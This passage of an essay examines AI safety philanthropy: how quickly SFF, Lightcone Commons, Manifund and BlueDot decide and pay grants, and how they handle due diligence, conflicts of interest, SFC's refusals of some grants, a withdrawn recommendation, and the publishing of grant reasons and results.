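The times start at different points. Manifund counts from a regrantor's recommendation, which leaves out any weeks a proposal spends waiting for a regrantor to notice it. For shared rounds, the count starts at the deadline. SFF stopped taking applications for its 2026 main round on April 22 and published its recommendations on September 30. Someone who thought of a project on April 23 would wait more than 17 months for a decision if SFF keeps similar dates in 2027.

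SFF addresses this problem with speculation grants. Ethan, who runs the company that operates SFF's rounds, wrote in the comments on *SFF is very suboptimal* that budget holders approved over $8 million in these grants in April and May 2026. That is about an eighth of what the main round later recommended.

Lightcone Commons is trying to shorten the rounds themselves. Applications for its first round closed on August 23, and recommendations were planned for October 23. One recipient, Manifold Markets, announced a $275,000 grant on November 1, so the round ran close to schedule for at least that company. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka told applicants to expect their money within a month of the decision, but funders have two months to pay.

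The platform now aims for a round every month. Applications for its second round close three weeks before the round ends. If monthly rounds keep that gap, an applicant will wait between three and seven weeks, or about five on average. Habryka has said he hopes for an average of two to three weeks, which would require a later cutoff or many direct grants between rounds.

Foundations also vary in speed. Astralis Foundation promised final decisions within eight weeks for *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, an open call for about $10 million of projects. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for AI safety research in May 2026 and expected to decide by the end of the summer, but it had announced no recipients by November 1.

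### Lightspeed's promises and applicants' waits

Habryka's first attempt at a fast round partly missed its dates. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* said most applicants would hear back around the start of August 2023. Those who needed money sooner could ask SFF's speculation budget holders to consider them and expect a reply within 14 days.

Over 200 people chose the quick option. On July 29, Lightspeed told them by email that the time for quick grants was over and that they would probably hear about the main round on August 14. Habryka later said that everyone had received an answer about a quick grant within two weeks. Both could be true, since applicants may have received an earlier message.

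Lightspeed sent most of its rejections on time, but the successful applicants had to wait. Habryka said the number of applications had led to mistakes that caused a delay of about four days. The bigger delay came from the funders, who had to decide how much to give and which evaluators to follow. He had allowed a week for this and now expected it to take about three. Funders can change their minds until the end of a round, which is one of the S-process's main attractions, but it also lets one busy donor hold up every grant.

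One applicant got an answer within a week but still had no money two months later. They thought reliability mattered more than speed, and suggested loans to tide people over until their grants arrived. Another applicant, who wanted to monitor wastewater in Nigeria, heard nothing for months and assumed the answer was no. When they asked about it in a public comment, Habryka found that Lightspeed's email had bounced.

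SFF's applicants have also had long waits, and an organization can't safely hire when it doesn't know how much it will get. Manifund once asked SFF for up to $1.2 million and learned about five months later that it would get $90,000. Stein-Perlman wrote that almost no applicant can predict how much SFF will give, because the funders settle the total and each evaluator's share only at the end.

### Why waiting hurts small projects

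Suppose a two-person project spends $10,000 a month and has $30,000 in the bank. A grant decision that takes three months arrives just as the money runs out, and one that takes five months comes two months too late. An organization with a year's reserves could wait for either. Other donors may not notice the emergency because, according to *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, nobody outside a project can tell whether it has all the money it needs or must find $30,000 to survive another quarter.

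Slow funding delays short experiments even if nobody runs out of money. Habryka pointed out that researchers may have to wait for one grant to test an idea and then for another to continue if the result is good. Three one-month experiments, each with its own application and a three-month wait, would take a year.

Regrantors can fill a gap when a group's funding is about to end. Apart Research warned in an appeal on Manifund that its funding would end in June 2025. Four regrantors gave it $115,000 that month, according to Manifund's grant record, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. The record doesn't show whether Apart would otherwise have closed. Apart had past work that regrantors could look up, so a newcomer in the same trouble might not have found help as quickly.

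### BlueDot's small grants

BlueDot's grants began as reimbursements for its students' project costs. In 2024, BlueDot tried to answer these requests within two working days. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* later reported 77 grants averaging about $650, mostly for computing. BlueDot then raised the maximum to $10,000 and began to support events and other work. Staff might call applicants who requested more than $5,000.

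BlueDot now makes grants of up to $20,000, according to its *Rapid Grants*, and the application form takes about 15 minutes. At its latest count, BlueDot had made 1,362 of these grants, worth $4.3 million in total, or about $3,200 each on average. Current and former students have a better chance than other applicants. Favoring them probably saves time, because staff may already know their work, but it makes the program less open to outsiders. BlueDot also can't send money to 23 countries, including China and India.

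Larger awards take longer. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* describes payments of $20,000 to $200,000 for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full time. The application takes about 45 minutes to fill out, and staff may review work samples, contact a reference and interview the applicant. BlueDot has made 84 of these grants, averaging about $63,000. It also gives $20,000 to $200,000 to new projects and to journalists and other media creators. Decisions on both take about four weeks, according to BlueDot's *Grants*.

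Open Philanthropy aimed to answer applicants to its *Career development and transition funding* program within six weeks. Coefficient later handed the program to BlueDot, whose career grants take an average of 12 days. This suggests that the handover saved applicants time, though six weeks was a target and the actual average may have been shorter.

### Small grants and single deciders

BlueDot's staff can decide on Rapid Grants quickly, from a short form, because the grants are small and little is lost if a $3,000 grant turns out badly. Other factors also affect speed. Seed Grants take about twice as long as career grants with the same $200,000 limit, probably because there is more to check about a new organization than about one person's plans.

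The Falcon Fund, SFF's speculation grants and Lightcone Commons' direct grants are fast because one person can decide. The Falcon Fund aims to approve grants of up to $150,000 in about a week, and each person with an SFF speculation budget has roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to spend. Manifund's regranting is fast because one person can decide and most grants are small, though Nanda could also give Forethought $200,000 on his own authority. Leo Gao's program also has one person making small grants. According to Manifund, it has made ten grants of $10,000 each.

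If a channel is fast because its grants are small, its mistakes will be small too, but one person deciding alone can make a large mistake just as quickly.

Neither explanation fits Coefficient's $10 million grant for Tsimerman's institute, which took 12 days and would normally have needed at least two people's approval. A foundation can evidently move quickly when its staff badly want a project to happen. Applicants to its open calls can't count on that speed, although they can often mention an urgent deadline.

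### More applications than people can read

Funding that is easy to get attracts many applicants. Fast Grants, which paid for urgent Covid-19 research, received more than 4,000 applications within a few days, according to UC Riverside's *Fast Grants Submissions have Reopened* (2020). For its second round, the program allowed 14 days for each decision and planned to stop taking applications once it had enough good ones.

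AI safety funders receive fewer applications but also have fewer people to review them. SFF's pool grew from about 120 proposals to 200 in a year, and evaluators who had agreed to 30 hours of work needed more time. Reviewers at grantmaking.ai screened out 143 of its 581 applications and endorsed 91, while 33 received money.

Stein-Perlman and Ethan disagree about whether a shorter form would mainly bring SFF more good projects or more careless ones. A commenter used to 100-page applications to the U.S. National Institutes of Health found SFF's form much easier, but noticed many near-duplicate questions. SFF could remove those without losing much information.

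Both could be right about the effects. Suppose a ten-hour form attracts 200 applicants and a one-hour form attracts 600. Applicants would spend 2,000 hours in total on the long form and 600 on the short one, a saving of 1,400 hours. If it takes five minutes to reject each of the 400 extra applications, the short form adds 33 hours of reading. That is more than SFF asks of an evaluator for a whole round, so the short form works only if someone else reads the applications first. A long form may also be a weaker test of effort than it used to be, because an applicant can have an AI system fill it in.

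Lightcone Commons combines a short form with staff who screen applications. The staff give each application a star rating, label it by subject, and attach a score from Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote the text. Coefficient goes further in Project Tailwind, its call for people to start AI safety organizations, by automatically filtering out submissions that appear AI-generated. This saves more time, but it can reject a proposal before anyone reads it, including one from a good researcher who writes poor English and may reasonably have used AI to draft it. A human evaluator can overlook a bad Pangram score in such cases.

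One of the grantmaking.ai team's complaints was that applicants had to fill in similar forms for five funders. Sharing applications saves them that work but gives each funder more to read. If 100 projects each apply to two of five funders, the average funder receives 40 applications, compared with 100 if all five share one pool.

Funders can reduce this burden by also sharing their evaluations, but their judgments then become somewhat less independent. A commenter on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* worried that the first few comments or famous names would sway reviewers, and suggested collecting reviewers' opinions privately first. The team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for the first round.

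AI can also do some of the reading. SFF's evaluators often relied on AI summaries, and Ethan said the company had added AI to the process in five to ten ways that year. One tool suggested improvements to evaluators' notes. Lightcone Commons gives evaluators AI tools with a generous usage budget and lets each person decide how to use them.

The best evidence on AI screening comes from outside AI safety. Stanford Impact Labs, a university program that funds research on social problems, tested an AI system on more than 200 past applications. The program's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that the system ranked them all in two days for about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process. The system was as good as generalist reviewers at picking out the proposals the program had funded. But the test measured agreement with past funding decisions, so a system could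 do well on it and still reject the unusual projects that regrantors hope to find.

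## Due diligence, conflicts of interest and accountability

Before a grant is paid, someone should confirm that the payment is legal, the applicant is honest and the person choosing the project is impartial. Someone should also review the results afterward. A grant can fail any one of these checks and pass the others. For example, a regrantor could legally give $20,000 to an honest roommate for sound research, but a stranger with a better project may not have been considered. An impartial evaluator can also pick an honest applicant whose project fails, and nobody will learn from the failure unless someone follows up.

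### Who does the checking

At Manifund, regrantors judge the project, and staff check that the grant is legal and charitable. Anyone can comment on a proposal, so outsiders sometimes catch problems that regrantors and staff missed.

SFF divides the work among more organizations. It publishes recommendations but doesn't pay grants (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs SFF's rounds, pays companies, and a separate grantmaking body pays charities. A charity typically gets its money within about 20 business days of approval, but checks on a payment from a donor-advised fund can add one to three months. Companies go through background checks, which can take just as long.

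Lightcone Commons lets evaluators recommend groups that never applied, but asks them to do basic fraud checks first. If a funder pays through the platform's nonprofit or its company, the staff do the final checks. Direct grantors can also make quick grants between rounds. According to *Lightcone Commons*, a funder can approve each of these grants personally, have the staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible.

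| | Manifund | SFF | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the payment legal? | Staff | The body that pays | Staff, or the funder if paying directly |
| Is the applicant honest? | Regrantors, staff and public commenters | Evaluators, plus background checks on companies | Evaluators, then whoever pays |
| Is the decider impartial? | Regrantors can disclose ties in public comments | Evaluators can challenge each other and disown a grant | Funders and other evaluators can challenge a recommendation |
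| Who looks at results? | Anyone who chooses to | The body that pays, if it asks for reports | Evaluators, if the group applies again |
| Who can refuse a grant? | Staff | The funders and SFC | Each funder, and staff for payments they handle |
| Who sees the reasons? | The public | Mostly funders and evaluators | Mostly funders and evaluators |

The legal check may depend on whether the payment is a grant or a fee for services. Habryka told applicants that, in his experience, sending grants to India was close to impossible. An Indian reader replied that the country's law on foreign donations doesn't cover payment for services in the ordinary course of business, so the platform's company might be able to hire a researcher there under contract. Habryka said most of his experience was with grants and that he would look into it.

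Honesty is harder to check than paperwork, because much of the relevant information is in rumors and private complaints. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) called for a system for reporting misconduct in AI safety, or several competing ones. He worried that it could discourage people from speaking or acting freely, but thought having no system was also bad. The Centre for Effective Altruism has a team that handles complaints, but the team doesn't focus on AI safety, and people disagree about how well it did in the FTX years.

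Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, replied that the field should have a kind of court that publishes its verdicts and reasons, so that events and training programs could rely on them. A court would let accused applicants respond, which they can't do when funders quietly avoid them. But a public verdict would also attach the accusation to the applicant's name, even if the court cleared them.

### Checking donors as well as grantees

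FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 showed that a donor's collapse can put grantees at risk. Under U.S. bankruptcy law, those managing a failed company's estate can try to recover payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the company was already insolvent and got too little in return. A grant brings the donor nothing of commercial value, so the estate can pursue a recipient who did nothing wrong. The FTX Future Fund began and ended in 2022, so all of its grants fell within the two-year period.

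Suppose a research group received $300,000 and had spent $250,000 of it on salaries when the donor went bankrupt. If the bankruptcy estate demands the full amount, the group must raise $250,000 from other donors, who would be paying for work already done.

Some grantees did have to repay. Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed in 2023 to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The estate also sued Lightcone, which was one reason Habryka's team didn't run Lightspeed Grants again. The lawsuit therefore also affected applicants who had never taken money from FTX.

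Young thinks Coefficient should have paid for investigations of both Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, and its own main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. He argues that the field depended heavily on a few rich people and had too little capacity to investigate them, partly because doing so would have been awkward. He doesn't accuse Moskovitz or Tuna of anything.

It isn't clear that an investigation by grantees would have uncovered the fraud at FTX. Its professional investors had more money at stake and missed it. Even a good investigator might have found only warning signs, and a small group offered a year's salaries would have been tempted to ignore them. Leaving every grant unspent for two years isn't practical either, because the group would get nothing done. Grantees can reduce the risk by raising money from several unrelated donors and keeping some of it in reserve.

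Grantees can do less to vet a donor when they don't know who the donor is. An anonymous donor supplied most of the money for Manifund's first regranting program, and two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million to the first Lightcone Commons round. The platforms may know who these donors are, but grantees have to trust the platforms' judgment of them.

Young, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, would welcome applications to the platform from investigative journalists. He also asked how funders could show that they would pay for partly hostile work, and whether they would listen to its findings. Because no funder can block another's grant on the platform, one funder could pay for an investigation of another, or of the platform itself.

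### Funding people they know

A regrantor's personal knowledge of an applicant is the main argument for regranting, but also its main source of bias. Evan Hubinger had mentored the leader of the team that became Timaeus, which helped him judge the project but also gave him a reason to want it to succeed. Programs can require regrantors to disclose personal ties, and can ask someone without such ties for a second opinion. Banning grants to people regrantors know would remove much of what regrantors contribute.

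Manifund's regrantors disclose some ties in their public comments. In the 2025 cycle, four regrantors gave Lightcone Infrastructure a total of $135,000. Lauren Mangla, who gave $50,000, wrote that she works at the AI Futures Project, which had been working with Lightcone on new projects, according to Manifund. Thomas Larsen, who works at the same organization, gave $10,000 and also included a note about conflicts of interest. Together, they directed 44% of the total. At least some of the rest came from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs a different organization.

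Individual disclosures don't reveal every connection. In May 2025, three other regrantors gave $5,000 each to the forecasting team at the AI Futures Project. None of them was funding his own employer, and the $15,000 total was small. But regrantors who fund each other's organizations may become less willing to criticize each other's choices, even if nobody breaks a rule.

Some connections are visible only in a project's name. In May 2026, Neel Nanda gave $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning," a name that suggests he was supervising the research. A supervisor may know better than anyone whether a project needs more money, but he may also share the credit for the resulting paper, so another regrantor's opinion would be useful.

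Chen has a different kind of conflict, because he runs Manifund and is also a regrantor. He made 30 of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle, giving about $92,000 in total. He approved AI Digest's project and contributed to it in the same comment. The risk is modest, because Manifund's approval covers legality and charitable purpose rather than quality, and his grants averaged only about $3,000. Manifund could remove it by having another employee approve any project he funds.

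Young has heard worse stories about regranting in general, including at least one of a regrantor who funded people they found attractive. He gave no names or details, so this is weak evidence about how common such behavior is. He suggested stronger reporting of conflicts, encouraged by letting people bet on whether each Lightcone Commons evaluator would fail to declare a conflict that others later judged important. Funders might spot problems early from the odds, but someone would still have to decide what counts as important, and evaluators with many enemies could attract unfair bets.

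SFF's 2025 round had a clear potential conflict of interest. Its main-track evaluators included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, the president and chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received $1.61 million in the round. But all but about $50,000 of that came from the freedom track, which had its own evaluators. Outsiders can work this out because SFF publishes the amounts by track and most of its evaluators' names.

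They can't do the same for evaluators whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't name. Three of the twelve were anonymous in 2025, according to SFF, and two were in 2026. Anonymity protects evaluators from lobbying and angry applicants, but it becomes harder to defend as evaluators gain influence. SFF expected the three freedom-track evaluators to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2026, but they directed $31.22 million, about half of the round.

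Lightcone Commons allows evaluators to use pseudonyms too, though Habryka expects new funders to trust such evaluators less. His launch announcement contains no rule about recommending one's own employer. If a funder follows such a recommendation, the evaluator benefits from both the grant to their employer and the 2% fee. Funders and other evaluators can point this out during the round, but only if they know about the connection.

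Habryka runs the platform, selects most of the evaluators, is one of them, and can remove a funder if the round deadlocks. Funders keep control of their own money, which limits his power. Applicants have less protection because they can't take part in the discussion.

A strict approach to conflicts of interest also has drawbacks. In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Scott Alexander listed "complicated conflicts of interest" among the reasons his team turned down some proposals, which meant those applicants lost a chance at funding because of whom they knew. In a field with so few grantmakers, automatically excluding friends and colleagues could leave some good projects with nobody able to judge them.

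### SFF's disputes over its 2026 round

SFF had a different problem in 2026. Its evaluators chose some projects that the company running the round then refused to process.

Tallinn's published priorities for the round included efforts to restrict AI through measures such as liability laws, speed limits and off-switches, so groups that campaign for these had good reason to apply. That summer, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that SFF had recently tried to introduce confusing eligibility policies, some of which were meant to keep it from funding a large share of "advocacy" projects.

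Stein-Perlman objected that the policies wasted evaluators' time, created uncertainty for several groups and could exclude good projects. Another evaluator from the round endorsed his post. They added that SFF had suggested they wait to write about their biggest concern until SFF settled on a final policy in September. They didn't say what the concern was.

SFC also invited outside organizations to comment on grants that people disagreed about. Nine accepted: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, the Foundation for American Innovation, and five that didn't want to be named. SFC asked participants to review 30 to 35 proposed grants, give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and add any comments.

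Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) states that the panel's opinions were never binding and that SFC made the final decision about which grants to process. Early messages had wrongly described the panel as a body that would vote on grants and could veto them. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the error, which he attributed to confusion inside the company about the panel's role.

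In a September 9 update, Ashkie acknowledged that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty," angered some evaluators and delayed decisions. He confirmed that SFC had declined to process some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. SFF and its critics therefore agree on much of what went wrong.

They disagree more about how much power SFC should have. SFC says it takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to arrange, so it must be free to refuse them when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. According to Manifund, SFC doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. It also doesn't want to recommend money for work that would predictably inflame public debate about AI. A campaign that encourages violence could lead to injuries and discredit peaceful groups with the same goals. SFC's position also follows from the unilateralist's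 curse, since the S-process lets one enthusiastic evaluator fund a project that everyone else considers harmful.

The argument against SFC's refusals is that they undermine the purpose of using competing evaluators. Funders choose evaluators with different views so that no single organization's opinion decides everything, but a company with a veto over all of them can recreate that problem. Whether a statement "inflames" public debate is also a matter of judgment, since people may disagree about whether a blunt warning that AI could kill everyone is reckless or accurate.

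SFC's right to refuse is easier to defend than the timing of its refusals. A company shouldn't have to arrange a payment it believes will do harm. But a group that doesn't learn its work is ineligible until September, five months after the April deadline, has lost time it could have spent on another application. Evaluators have also lost the hours they spent on its proposal.

The panel also has conflicts of interest. SFC chose its members from organizations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and wanted their opinions partly because they work in the same areas as the applicants. They therefore know the subject, but some may compete with the applicants for money, staff and attention. SFC shares the number of positive and negative opinions with evaluators and speculation budget holders, but only its staff and the funders see who said what. This secrecy lets members speak freely about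 groups they may have to work with later, but it also prevents an applicant from answering a rival's criticism.

SFC says it may consult the panel more often if AI causes more upheaval, because it would then expect more projects to carry serious risks. It expects to consult the panel less if AI causes less upheaval. It also plans to invite new members over time. A wider range of members would help, especially if some were organizations that don't seek money from SFF.

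### The withdrawn recommendation

Another dispute followed the announcement of the results on September 30. Three days later, SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. SFF, as quoted by Manifund, said it had learned of public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF." Wentworth had already received a speculation grant, but the funders wouldn't pay the rest of the recommended money.

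There are good reasons to let funders withdraw a published recommendation. A recommendation isn't a payment, and SFF warns that details may change. Tallinn and Moskovitz shouldn't have to support someone whose public statements disturb them just because they learned of those statements a few days late. SFF also announced the withdrawal, so people who had seen the original list didn't have to guess what had happened.

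But the stated reason was Wentworth's public statements, not the quality of his research. "The values of SFF" is a vague standard, and other grantees may avoid controversial subjects if they can't tell what would violate it. Grantees may also start spending once they see their names on a public list. Suppose a researcher receives a $50,000 speculation grant, then turns down a job because of a $150,000 recommendation. If SFF withdraws the remaining $100,000, the researcher keeps the $50,000 but has already given up the job.

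SFF could avoid some of this harm by searching for public statements before it publishes the results and telling applicants what conduct could lead it to withdraw a grant. It could also keep withdrawn recommendations on its list with a note. In 2025 it put an asterisk beside grants that evaluators disowned. But Wentworth's name no longer appears in the 2026 results, so a reader who sees only the list wouldn't know that SFF had recommended him.

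### A platform without vetoes

Lightcone Commons takes nearly the opposite approach. If one funder objected to a researcher's public statements, that funder could withdraw its share of the money, and the others could pay more to make up the difference.

SFC's refusals ended some grants in SFF's round, but a refusal by Habryka would mainly make payment less convenient, because the funder could still pay the recipient directly. A refusal could matter more to a donor who gives through a donor-advised fund. If the recipient is an independent researcher, that donor would have to find another charity willing to sponsor the work.

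This protects unpopular projects, but it also removes a safeguard against harmful ones. Critics can warn the other funders, who are free to ignore them. Responsibility is also hard to assign if a shared grant does damage. Suppose four funders each pay a quarter of a grant because two evaluators recommended it. Each funder trusted an evaluator, each evaluator expected the funders to make up their own minds, and the platform only handled the payment. SFC, at least, says it is responsible for the effects of the grants it arranges.

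A veto does little good when a bad grant would mostly waste money, and it may stop an excellent project that one person dislikes. But if a bad grant could get people hurt or spread dangerous information, a final check by someone who accepts responsibility is worth some lost opportunities. Lightcone Commons' funders could create such a check for their own money by agreeing to consult an outside expert on a short list of risky subjects.

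### Reporting reasons and results

SFC's claim to take responsibility for effects is hard to reconcile with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's practice, since the fund says it generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant. The organization that pays the grant may still require reports, and companies that receive SFC's money agree to spend it only on a stated purpose. Groups that want more money must also persuade the next year's evaluators, who may ask what they did with the last grant. But groups that never reapply can avoid this review, and they probably include many of the failures.

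On Lightcone Commons, evaluators in later rounds will be able to read earlier comments about an organization if the commenters made them widely visible. This should help evaluators learn about past problems, though, as at SFF, it works best for organizations that apply again.

Manifund publishes more about why grants were made than about what they achieved. Its record of the 2025 cycle highlights eight projects, which received $1.11 million in total. Regrantors made 25 decisions to fund these projects, counting each regrantor's support for a project once, and the record shows a written reason for 19 of them. The other six account for about $65,000, or 6% of the money. Donors can therefore see why regrantors made nearly all of the large grants, but the record has no column for what the projects achieved.

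The Long-Term Future Fund once explained many of its grants in long public reports. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues covered 18 grants worth $982,469 in *July 2021*, a report they called "substantially delayed." The last such report covered grants up to March 2024. The fund closed in August 2026 without publishing another, so donors got no similar account of its final two years.

The delays are understandable because explaining grants takes time. If a manager needs two hours to explain each grant, a fund that makes 150 grants a year needs 300 hours, or 60 weeks of work for someone who spends five hours a week on the fund. Manifund avoids the backlog by asking each regrantor to comment when they make the grant, while the reasons are fresh. A few sentences take minutes to write but tell readers less than a careful report would.

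When the LTFF closed, it had about $2.8 million left. It decided to spend roughly three-quarters of this on the kinds of projects it had traditionally funded, mainly through Lightcone Commons, which waived its fees. The rest went toward starting the Transformative AI Fund under Lowe Lundin. The new fund took a different name partly so that donors would judge it on its own record rather than the LTFF's reputation. That gives Lundin a reason to publish results early, since donors have little other evidence by which to judge the fund.

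### Does publicity improve decisions?

Publishing the reasons for grants affects other people's behavior. Coefficient paid for most of a research review after Nanda's small grant drew attention to it, and outsiders' comments led Manifund to pause two grants. These examples come from Manifund, which has an interest in whether publishing reasons is seen to work. It's harder to find evidence that regrantors themselves choose better because they have to explain their decisions. They might think more carefully, or they might favor projects that are easy to defend in public, which would weaken one of the main arguments for letting individuals decide alone.

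Publicity can also change how applicants behave. Young has heard that groups of friends put on an act for the regrantors among them. The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private partly to prevent this. Chen respects the reasoning but suspects the secrecy may not have worked. Manifund names its regrantors, which makes flattery easier but also lets outsiders notice when a regrantor funds a friend. If people in a group already know who holds a budget, secrecy mostly keeps that information from outsiders.

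Public records can harm applicants. An employee seeking funding to leave a job may not want their employer to find the proposal. A group working with governments may need to keep its plans confidential. A failed appeal also remains online for later funders to see. EA Funds made public reports optional for its grantees in 2021, which protects such applicants but leaves donors with an incomplete record.

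The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) keeps more of this information private. It says it may share applications with people who help evaluate them and with other funders who might be interested, but with no one else unless the applicant agrees. It gives feedback only to applicants it recommends for money in an S-process round, so a rejected group doesn't learn whether evaluators found its plan weak, SFC considered it too risky, or nobody read past the summary. SFF could privately tell applicants which of these happened, and this would take far less time than a full explanation.
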